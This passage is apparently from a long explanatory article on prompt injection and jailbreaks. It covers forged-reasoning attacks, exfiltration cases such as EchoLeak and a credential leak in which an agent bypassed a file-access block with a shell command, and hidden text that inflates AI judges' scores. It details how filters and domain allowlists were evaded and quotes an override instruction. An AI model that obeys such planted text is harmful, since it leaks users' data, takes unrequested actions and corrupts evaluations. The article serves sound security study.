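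The probe scores moved in the same direction. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the destyled versions. When the researchers sorted 626 attempts by CoTness, the success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

Even replacing the phrase "The user" lowered the success rate from 61% to 42%, and normalising only the syntax lowered it to 26%. Ye and colleagues report these results for gpt-oss-20b alone, but elsewhere they give a rate above 80% for that model, so the starting point is unclear.

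The paper's title makes the fall from 61% to 10% easy to misread. Those figures are for harmful requests that a user types into a chat with forged reasoning attached, so they don't show how often a web page can take over an agent. The closed models had no system prompt, so by Willison's test the attacks on them are jailbreaks of the kind in case (a). Ye and colleagues call them prompt injections because the user's text imitates text from a more privileged role.

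These results are also somewhat dated. In their write-up, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect the models have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning, but are no better at identifying where it came from.

### The same idea tested on agents

In separate experiments on indirect injection, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise Wikipedia pages in which they had hidden a command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model tested.

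They then ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b without any forged reasoning. They kept the command's wording the same and varied the text around it using 212 templates, some of which stated that the command came from the user. The success rate was 2% among the attempts with the lowest Userness and 70% among those with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each template claimed. This is better evidence about case (b) than the destyling result, though it comes from a single open model.

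### Recognising a role and acting on it

Ye and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of perception. Other work from 2026 suggests that this is too simple.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used probes to distinguish a command a user wants carried out from the same command inside a note the user wants summarised. The probes scored about 0.92 on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did so even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role, so they weren't just detecting punctuation. These models therefore represent the difference between an instruction and data, at least when nobody is trying to disguise one as the other.

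Yu and colleagues then edited the part of Qwen's activations that corresponds to role and checked which of two tools the model chose. Edits in layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, while edits in layers 18 to 22 changed it 82% to 98% of the time. The role was readable in earlier layers than those where editing it had much effect.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports something similar for Qwen3-4B playing a customer service agent. A probe could detect an attack in the early layers, but interventions before layer 19 hardly changed whether the model complied. So a model can comply with an attack even when the attack is detectable in its early layers.

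The probe method may also work less well outside the models it was developed on. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted it to newer Qwen and Gemma models and measured how strongly untrusted text registered as system text. In this exploratory test, the scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 on the same scale.

These results don't refute role confusion, because the quoted commands in Yu and colleagues' probe test weren't disguised as text from a trusted source, while the forgeries were. But some injections may succeed even when the model recognizes the text as data, and better role perception alone wouldn't stop those.

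### Jailbreaks that need no confusion about roles

*Jailbroken* offered two explanations for jailbreaks in 2023, and neither involves mistaking one source for another.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make the first two aims conflict with the third. In one attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training discourages the model from refusing such a harmless instruction. A refusal is unlikely to follow that phrase, so the model answers the forbidden question. When the researchers changed the opening phrase to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped answering the question. They named the technique "prefix injection", although it is a jailbreak. The model writes the opening phrase itself, so it isn't mistaken about who wrote it.

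The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that a model's first round of training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, had learned to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Their safety training probably included no requests in that form. The models answered requests encoded this way. Attacks based on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing.

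Those success rates are now out of date, but the explanations have lasted better. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the competition inside two models of about seven billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when they switched off certain heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they switched off certain others, which they called continuation heads.

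On one set of harmful requests, the jailbreak succeeded against the Llama model 16% of the time. Amplifying three safety heads reduced this to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. These results fit the idea that a tendency to continue the text competes with a learned tendency to refuse, though the experiment covers one type of jailbreak on two small, old models.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) follows up on mismatched generalisation by testing the idea that a model may resist several tricks individually but fail when they are combined, because its safety training didn't cover the combination.

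Jailbreaks don't all exploit the same weakness either. *HARC* (2026) tracks two internal signals while a model reads a prompt, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. DAN prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harm signal, but the refusal signal was active.

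### Training models to rank instructions by source

OpenAI's ranking of roles is useful only if its models follow it, so the company trains them to. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe one method ("IH" stands for "instruction hierarchy"). They express the ranking as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable responses. Start with every possible response and go down the ranking from system to tool. At each role *i*, keep only the responses that also satisfy that role's instructions, unless this would leave none:

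> Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

*B* is the set of responses still allowed, and *Cᵢ* is the set that role *i* would accept. If the developer requires JSON and the user asks for French, the model should answer in JSON with French text. If the user asks for plain prose instead, no response can satisfy both the developer and the user, and the model should still answer in JSON.

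Each training exercise contains a high-ranking instruction that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model, acting as the attacker, writes a lower-ranking message and revises it several times based on how the model being trained responds. The program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning makes passing answers more likely. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, since a model could otherwise score well by refusing too much. Leaving these out lowered the helpfulness score from 0.773 to 0.613.

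They applied the method to GPT-5-Mini. On OpenAI's internal set of injections against agents, the model went from resisting 44% of attacks to resisting 100%, with no change to the system prompt. However, the attacks in that set were fixed in advance, and the model's score on a public benchmark rose only from 88% to 91%. On a set of difficult, safety-sensitive conversations, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, but for that test the researchers put a written safety policy in the system prompt.

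That condition shows why ranking applies more directly to injection than to case (a). In an injection, lower-ranking text conflicts with higher-ranking text, and the exercises train the model on such conflicts. In case (a), the user's message is the only text, so the rule has nothing to compare it with and the refusal has to come from safety training. A developer can turn a jailbreak into a conflict between ranks by writing the safety policy into the system prompt, but then the model is no longer bare. Guo and colleagues also left jailbreaks out of the exercises because a short program can't grade them objectively.

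Ranking instructions by source depends on the model correctly identifying where each piece of text came from. If it mistakes a sentence on a web page for the user's, it will give that sentence the user's authority. *When Context Gets Root* describes a related danger. When an application itself puts untrusted text under a privileged marker, training the model to follow the ranking makes that text more influential. The ranks are also coarse, since every tool result has the same one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a numbered privilege level to any stretch of text, even within one message, although the model would still have to learn to follow these levels.

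### How far role confusion unites the two

Ye and colleagues argue that a wide range of jailbreaks and injections exploit the same flaw in how models connect text with roles. Their experiments support this for forged reasoning, which worked both in a user's message and on a web page. But they leave open whether other families of attack fit the theory, and in a footnote they limit their claim about jailbreaks to those that impersonate a privileged role.

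The jailbreak that Deng and colleagues studied may be another case of this kind. The attacker takes a short phrase that invites the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's message to just after it, where the model's answer would normally begin. The phrase works much better there. Its effect seems to come partly from its position relative to the role markers and partly from the competition between continuing and refusing.

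Poor role perception doesn't explain the Base64 jailbreak. A model with perfect role perception would identify the encoded request as coming from the user, who is entitled to ask for things. It would still need to recognise the request as harmful and refuse it. Conversely, a model that always refused harmful requests could still forward a private email because a web page contained an instruction to do so.

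## How does an injection leak data or trigger unwanted actions?

An injection leaks data when planted text gets a model to put private information somewhere the attacker can read it. It triggers an unwanted action when the text gets the model to use a tool, such as a payment or delete function, in a way the user never asked for. These are two of the five kinds of harm that an injection can do:

| What is harmed | What happens | Example |
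|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Private data reaches an outsider | An assistant forwards a user's email to a stranger |
| Integrity of actions | An agent does something its user didn't ask for | A web page gets an agent to buy running shoes |
| Integrity of judgements and answers | A score, ranking or answer shifts | A hidden line in a CV raises the applicant's score |
| Availability | The system stalls or its output becomes useless | A web page asks for the word "cabbage" five million times |
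| Safety rules | The model produces forbidden content (a jailbreak) | Hidden text gets an assistant to write what it would normally refuse to |

The running shoes and the cabbage come from live web pages described in *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One injection can do several kinds of harm. For example, a page that gets an agent to email a customer list to a stranger causes both an unwanted action and a leak.

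### How the data gets out

In a typical leak, the model first reads the planted text. Private data enters the same context window because the user supplied it or the application fetched it. The model then writes an output that carries the data to the attacker.

Leaked data often leaves through an image in the model's answer. Many chat products display answers written in Markdown, a formatting language that allows links and images. To display an image, the user's browser requests it from the web address in the answer. That address can contain extra text, and the server can record all of it. If the model writes an image address that ends with someone's salary, the browser sends the salary to the server's owner as soon as the answer appears. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it.

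*Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023), by the security firm PromptArmor, describes an early example involving Writer, a writing assistant for businesses. In the demonstration, a user asked Writer for a report, uploaded a file of client data and added a web page as a source. Small white text on the page instructed the model to add an image whose address included the contents of the file. The file contained invented social security numbers, revenues and salaries, and PromptArmor recovered all of them from its own server's logs.

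Writer had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material, but the list included cloudfront.net, where PromptArmor had put its server. When PromptArmor reported the problem, Writer replied that it wasn't a security issue because real customer accounts had no access to websites. PromptArmor disagreed and published its findings on 15 December 2023. Four days later, Writer no longer displayed such images or clickable links.

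### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack in detail in *EchoLeak* (2025), based on Aim's findings.

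The employee doesn't have to open the email. Some time after it arrives, they ask Copilot about, say, an internal project. Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents, and the model reads them together. The attacker then had to get past three protections:

1. A classifier checked incoming text for injections. The attacker worded the email as a normal request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
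2. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. It recognised links with the address right beside the link text, but missed a Markdown variant that puts the address on a separate line. The attack now worked if the employee clicked the link.
3. To avoid the need for a click, the attacker had Copilot write an image instead. Here the content security policy got in the way, because it blocked images from unknown domains. However, it allowed a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address given to it. The image pointed to Teams, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in it.

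The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details on 11 June, and had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

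Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in real use. The only known thefts were the researchers' own tests, and PromptArmor had taken data from a live product, Writer, in much the same way 18 months earlier. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products. The new part was how little the victim had to do. Writer's user had to choose the attacker's page as a source, whereas Copilot's user only had to receive an email and later ask a question.

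Neither attack needed the model to write anything forbidden. Copilot is meant to summarise project files, and including a picture in an answer breaks no safety rule. The same answer would be harmless if the company owned the server that hosted the picture. The people who found EchoLeak described the fault as one of privilege. TechRepublic quotes them as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

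### Other ways out

Lists of approved domains have failed in several other products covered on Willison's blog. In September 2025, researchers found that the list for Salesforce's Agentforce included a domain whose registration had expired. They registered it and received customers' sales leads. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data sent in a web address. One malicious email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Willison reported this in January 2026, after Superhuman had fixed it.

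Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data to only a few domains, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor's attack gave the agent a key to the attacker's Anthropic account and had it upload the user's files to that account.

A leak from Anthropic's Claude chatbot in July 2026 worked through links alone, without an image or an approved domain. To keep the model from adding private data to a web address, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Instructions on the site directed the model to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. The model's page requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which Paul obtained. Anthropic has since stopped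 the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that these systems all have access to private data, read content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over its user's data. In EchoLeak, the company's files were the private data, the email was the untrusted content, and the image request was the communication.

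Users can create this combination themselves without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to models, encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. An email tool can read private messages, and anyone can send it a hostile one. If the user adds a tool that opens web pages, the agent can also send data out. GitHub's official MCP tool had all three capabilities by itself, since it could read issues posted by strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes.

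Vendors had promptly fixed almost all the earlier leaks Willison listed, usually by blocking the route the data took out rather than by making the model ignore the injection. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes the same approach by limiting outgoing requests. An attacker can change an answer without receiving any data, and OpenAI warns that an injection can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour or the accuracy of its answers in this mode.

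This kind of theft requires all three capabilities, but having them doesn't guarantee that an attempt will work. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where automated checks largely replace requests for the user's approval. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts based on 72 indirect injections, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any such check would catch a project whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-sounding program that itself steals the data.

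### Extracting a system prompt

An attacker may want the system prompt itself. Reddy and Gujral trace the term "prompt leaking" to Perez and Ribeiro, who in 2022 distinguished it from "goal hijacking", where the attacker makes the model do a different task. Twitter users leaked the Remoteli.io bot's prompt that year by getting it to recite its instructions. They needed no hidden image to get the text out, because a public chatbot replies directly to the person who asked. An instruction hidden in a web page would need some other way to send the text to the attacker.

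Extracting a secret prompt is also a jailbreak if a safety rule forbids disclosing it, perhaps because the prompt explains how the product detects abuse. It isn't a jailbreak if the company only wants to keep the wording from competitors.

Unit 42 rates system prompt leakage as critical, the same level as destroying a database, partly because attackers can use a stolen prompt to design better jailbreaks. That seems too high as a general rule, because leaking a prompt that contains a password is serious, but leaking one that consists mostly of instructions to be friendly is not.

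### Unwanted actions

An application runs an agent's tool calls with the permissions the user has granted, so an injection only has to change which call the model writes, or one detail in it, such as the recipient of a payment. An agent that can delete files can do damage without the full lethal trifecta, because it needs neither access to secrets nor a way to send information to the attacker.

The security company Zscaler found a live scam that targeted coding agents through a fake documentation page for a Python library. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the attackers pushed their site up the search results so that agents would come across it. They hid text on the page telling any agent with a coding task that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, with instructions for buying one in cryptocurrency. The key was fake, and the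 money went to the attackers.

Zscaler sent its own agent to the site in a sandbox, running it with 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. This shows that the page could get an agent to pay, but not that anyone lost money to it. A small fee for a software key is a plausible expense in a coding task, so the request looks less suspicious than one of Unit 42's examples, a hidden comment telling the reader to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

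An agent's skill at getting round obstacles can also help the attacker. In November 2025, PromptArmor planted instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as a technical guide, and had Google's coding tool Antigravity read it. The instructions told the agent to collect the user's cloud-storage credentials. These were in a file that the project listed as excluded from its shared code, and Antigravity by default won't open such files. When the Gemini model running the agent tried to open the file and failed, it printed the contents with a shell command. Following the instructions, the agent then opened a web address containing the credentials, on a site that logs incoming requests for anyone who signs up. That site was on Antigravity's default list of approved domains.

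### Injections found on the open web

Researchers testing products found most of these leaks. Several teams have also searched the web for injections planted by other people. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added pages from two services that scan internet-connected machines, then used a partly manual process to remove tutorials and news articles from the matches. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real injections. In Common Crawl alone, injections appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

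The researchers sorted the injections by apparent aim, and some had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material from being reused | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempted thefts targeted the system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. Most of the disruptive injections were instructions to produce junk, such as a string of random numbers, and only 157 contained destructive commands. Site operators had placed 78% of all the injections on their own sites, often to keep AI companies' crawlers away, and many of them probably wouldn't think of themselves as attackers.

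Khodayari and colleagues tested how often such text works by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, without the code that shows which parts are hidden. In six runs the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. Some of the low rates for other formats are misleading because long pages exceeded the models' context windows and the runs failed. The models had no tools, so the test didn't measure how often an agent would send data or make a payment.

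Unit 42's study used Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data and found a more hostile mix of aims. The most common were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%), but Unit 42 doesn't say how many cases these percentages cover. It describes 12 cases in detail, and a separate page with hidden text meant to get a scam advert past an AI reviewer. Four of the 12 tried to make an agent spend money, and one asked for a company's contact data. Unit 42 rated severity by what each injection would do if it worked, so a "critical" rating doesn't mean that anything was destroyed.

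The two studies probably looked at quite different sets of pages. Destructive commands made up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its injections in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 of theirs, under 2%, as visible.

In April 2026, Google reported on its own search of Common Crawl, in which it looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few crude attempts at theft. Attackers seemed to make little use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many pages that was. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection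 Payloads Caught in the Wild*, whose examples include fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys.

These searches would miss many of the more capable attacks. EchoLeak arrived by email, and its author avoided the stock phrases that Google and Khodayari and colleagues searched for. Paul's site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so an ordinary crawler would have saved a harmless page. The low number of attempted thefts is therefore good evidence that crude attempts are rare on public web pages, but weak evidence about targeted attacks on companies. In August 2026, OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the biggest risk to applications built on language models, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) describes the number of incidents as limited.

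## How can hidden text change the score an AI judge gives?

Text hidden in a submission can change the score because an AI judge reads it together with the marking instructions. In tests from 2025 and 2026, one hidden sentence made some judges accept every paper they read but had little effect on others.

In tests from 2025 and 2026, one hidden sentence was enough to make some judges accept every paper they read, while others hardly reacted.

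### What the judge receives

The developer of an AI judge writes a prompt containing a rubric, which lists what to assess and on what scale. The application adds the submission, and the model returns a score. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used a typical prompt. It told the model to review a paper submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and included the fact that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of papers. The model had to rate soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, list strengths and weaknesses, and give an overall rating from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). The paper's text came after these instructions.

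Other judges choose between submissions instead of scoring them. Their prompt contains a question and two or more answers labelled A, B and so on, and the model names the best one. Developers use such judges to compare models on leaderboards and to label training data.

The effect of hidden text is easy to write down. Let *J(p, x)* be the score that a judge gives submission *x* under rubric *p*, and let *h* be the hidden text:

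> shift = J(p, x ⊕ h) − J(p, x)

Researchers can measure how much hidden text changes a score by running the same document through the judge twice, with and without the text. An employer or a conference sees only the score for the document as submitted, so it can't tell whether an 8 was earned or was a 6 that hidden text raised.

A submission always comes from someone who wants a good result, unlike many of the web pages an assistant reads, whose authors don't care what it does with them. That makes the submission untrusted text even when its author is honest, and the author controls the whole document. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that screen job applications, points out that a human may also inspect the document, which is why attackers hide the text.

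Hiding text from people but not from the judge is often simple, because a PDF stores its text separately from how the page looks. Keuper put a sentence into a paper in white type and in tiny type, then checked which tools picked it up. ChatGPT and PyMuPDF, a common program for extracting text, read both versions. Google's Gemini web service read neither, apparently because it worked from an image of the page. Mistral's document reader picked up the hidden text when given the PDF, but not when given an image.

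A more elaborate method changes the font, which links each stored character to the shape that appears on the page. An attacker can alter those links so that a person sees a harmless copyright notice where the software extracts an instruction.

### Text optimised to win: JudgeDeceiver

The simplest attack is to tell the judge to give a high score. An attacker can also have a computer search for a string of words that makes the judge choose their answer, even if the string means little to a person. Or they can fill the submission with praise, claims of authority or confident language, without telling the judge to do anything. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), a study of résumé screening, includes another attack, in which hidden text contradicts the job's stated requirements so that the judge measures the applicant against different ones.

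*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges, credits JudgeDeceiver with being the first to use a computer search in this way. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed it to make a judge prefer one chosen answer to a question, whatever the competing answers are. The search looks for a short string δ to attach to the chosen answer, and tries to make this total as small as possible:

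> L(δ) = α · L₁ + β · L₂ + λ · L₃

*L₁* falls as the judge becomes more likely to write a particular verdict, such as a sentence saying that answer B is better. *L₂* falls as the judge becomes more likely to write the single token that names the option, here "B". *L₃* falls as the string reads more like natural text, which makes the string harder for a filter to detect. The weights α, β and λ set how much each part counts.

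In the first version of the paper, the search started from the word "correct" repeated 20 times. In each round, the program estimated which replacement tokens were most likely to lower the total, tried a batch of them and kept the best. The attacker doesn't know the competing answers, so GPT-3.5 wrote stand-ins for them. Judges also tend to favour answers in certain positions, so the search tested the attacker's answer in every position.

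Shi and colleagues tried the attack on two small open models, Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5, using 20 questions with 50 competing answers each. Without the attack, the judges chose the better answer about 86% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. With it, they chose the attacker's answer 88% to 93% of the time. A manually written sentence praising the answer worked only about 10% of the time on OpenChat and 20% on Mistral.

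The handwritten sentence was even less effective than that suggests. On one set of questions it won 18.8% of Mistral's comparisons, but it won from both positions only 0.2% of the time, so nearly all its wins depended on the answer's position. The optimised strings won from both positions 79% to 87% of the time.

The attacker behind these numbers had full access to the judge's weights and prepared a new string for every question. This setup is realistic for an attack on a known open model, but much less so for a job applicant who doesn't know what software the employer uses. The final version of the paper adds case studies on AI-powered search, tool selection by agents, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a judge's preferences help train another model. A skewed verdict there is a form of data poisoning, because the trained model learns from it.

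Some attack phrases need less preparation. Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for short phrases that would raise the score of any text. Some also worked on models they hadn't used in the search, pushing scores to the maximum whatever the text was like. Judges that compared two texts were much less vulnerable than judges that gave scores, though JudgeDeceiver shows that comparison doesn't make a judge safe.

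### Praise, confidence and polish

Text that contains no instruction can also sway a judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested persuasive language on judges that marked solutions to maths problems. The persuasive language raised the scores of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average. Larger models weren't much better at resisting it, and the effect persisted when the prompt warned against persuasion. The shift is fairly small, but maths should be one of the harder subjects in which to sway a judge, since a solution is either right or wrong.

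*Turning Bias into Bugs* automates the process with a program that edits an answer's style while keeping its meaning. The program tries different edits, checks the judge's score after each one and learns which edits raise it. Unlike JudgeDeceiver, it needs no access to the judge's weights. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers were similarly sensitive to how confidently authors stated their claims.

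The simplest method may be to have an AI rewrite the paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls this "paper laundering" and reports that a single rewrite, with no hidden text and no knowledge of the judge, is enough to raise scores. Such a rewrite doesn't break any current conference policy, and the author can openly disclose it.

Polished writing can have the same effect on a paper's score as a hidden instruction, so removing every hidden instruction wouldn't make the scores reliable. Polish is hardly prompt injection, though, since it doesn't override anything the developer wrote.

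### Tests on newer judges

Keuper took 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and had ten models review each one three times. One copy was unchanged, one began with a sentence praising the paper and asking for high scores, and one began with a sentence criticising it and asking for low scores. The table shows the share of papers that seven of the models rated 6 (borderline accept) or higher:

| Judge | No added text | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
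|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human reviewers gave such a rating 43% of the time. Most of the models already gave it so often that a request for high scores could hardly raise the acceptance rate. Mistral Medium's rate rose by only one percentage point, but a request for low scores cut it from 99% to 0%, so the small rise doesn't show resistance. The request for low scores is the better measure of how much the injected sentence affected the scores.

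The hidden sentence barely changed the ratings from Llama and DeepSeek, probably because these models follow instructions poorly rather than because they are secure. More than half of their ratings broke the rubric by using values that don't exist on ICLR's scale, such as 4.

The hidden sentence had little effect on the models' summaries of the papers, so someone who checked only a summary's accuracy would have had no reason to doubt the score.

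Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. They used the altered font to place one instruction at the start of each paper, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and write only a positive review. They excluded papers that a model had already rated 8 or higher and counted how many of the rest rose to 8 or more.

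For Gemini 3 Flash, this share was between 63% and 69%, depending on the conference. For GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, it was over 90% at two conferences and 26% at the third. The share was much lower for GPT-5.4, at most 5%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, at most 8%. GPT-5.4-mini never raised a paper to 8.

The high figures can be misleading because the group of low-rated papers was sometimes small. Gemini 3 Flash had rated only about 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so raising the scores of 63% of those changes the result for about 8% of all the papers. GPT-5.4 was stricter, having rated 96% of the same papers below 8, and was also harder to influence.

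The instruction's position also mattered. With the instruction at the end, Gemini 3 Flash raised 87% of the low-rated ICLR 2023 papers to a score of 8 or more. Repeating the instruction up to nine times brought no consistent gain. The wording mattered most, so a test that uses only one injected sentence, like the main test here, can make a model look safer than it is.

In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tried 15 kinds of wording on 13 models, hiding the text in white one-point type in a corner of the last page. Each judge gave a paper up to five points on each of seven criteria, for a maximum of 35, and a score of 21 or more counted as an acceptance. Some of the 200 documents were conference templates with no scientific content, which no judge should accept.

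The open model Mistral Small did worst. The most effective wording raised the share of papers it accepted by 86 percentage points, and another, which relied on misspelt words, added almost 14 points to the average score it gave. Most of the 15 wordings had no effect on Qwen3 30B, an open model of similar size. Among the commercial models, GPT-5 accepted no additional papers with any of the wordings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted at most 2% more.

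Claims about the paper's reputation often backfired. A hidden text saying that a workshop had unanimously endorsed the paper lowered the average scores from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.7 to 1 point out of 35. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the models treated the claim as irrelevant.

Sahoo and colleagues call their texts "jailbreaks", since they adapted them from jailbreak research, but a generous review isn't forbidden content.

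The three studies got very different results with GPT-5-mini. Keuper's sentence raised its acceptance rate from 54% to 100%. Li and colleagues' instruction lifted only 7% to 8% of its low-rated papers to 8 or more, and none of Sahoo and colleagues' texts increased the number of papers it accepted. The threshold explains part of the gap, because Keuper counted a rating of 6 as an acceptance. It can't explain all of it, since at most 20% of the low-rated papers in Li and colleagues' test gained any points. The studies also used different rubrics and varied the position and wording of the hidden text. Keuper's sentence read like an opinion of the paper followed by a request, and it didn't tell the model to ignore anything, which may have made it harder for a model trained to detect attacks to recognize.

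Two other experiments had the same problem of generous judges. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the hidden prompts from real papers on two papers, but the model already rated them 8 and 8.3 without it. The model also kept listing weaknesses despite the prompt's instruction not to. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used rejected papers from arXiv, a site where scientists share their work. These papers scored above the borderline for acceptance before the researchers altered them, possibly because their authors had improved them after the rejection.

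### When one point matters

An average shift doesn't show how many decisions change. Suppose an employer has a model rate 1,000 applicants out of ten and interviews everyone with a score of at least 8. The following figures are invented:

| Score | Applicants | Interview? | Interview with one more point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or lower | 660 | No | No |
| 7 | 190 | No | Yes |
| 8 or higher | 150 | Yes | Yes |

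Now suppose hidden text adds one point to an applicant's score. An applicant who goes from 5 to 6 passes many others but still doesn't get an interview. One who goes from 7 to 8 does, and one who already had a 9 would have got an interview anyway. The extra point changes the outcome only for the 190 people just below the cut-off.

If 50 applicants from across the applicant pool used the trick, the average score would rise by about 0.05, which nobody would notice. About 19% of them, or nine or ten people, would get an interview they would otherwise have missed. If the employer had only 150 interview places, nine or ten other applicants would lose theirs.

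Sahoo and colleagues found the same pattern. One of their texts raised GPT-5-mini's scores by an average of 1.84 points out of 35, but the model accepted no more papers than before. Another raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by 2.54 points, about 0.7 on a ten-point scale, and the share of papers it accepted rose by 13 percentage points. Because a higher score doesn't always change the decision, their measure of vulnerability gives a weight of 0.9 to a change from rejection to acceptance and 0.1 to a change within the same broad category.

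Using several judges reduces the shift in the overall score but doesn't remove it. A paper at ICLR gets three or four initial reviews. If one of four reviewers relies on an AI and hidden text raises that reviewer's score from 5 to 8, the paper's average goes up by 0.75. That would rarely be enough to get a bad paper accepted, but it could easily be enough for a borderline one.

### The hidden prompts in scientific papers

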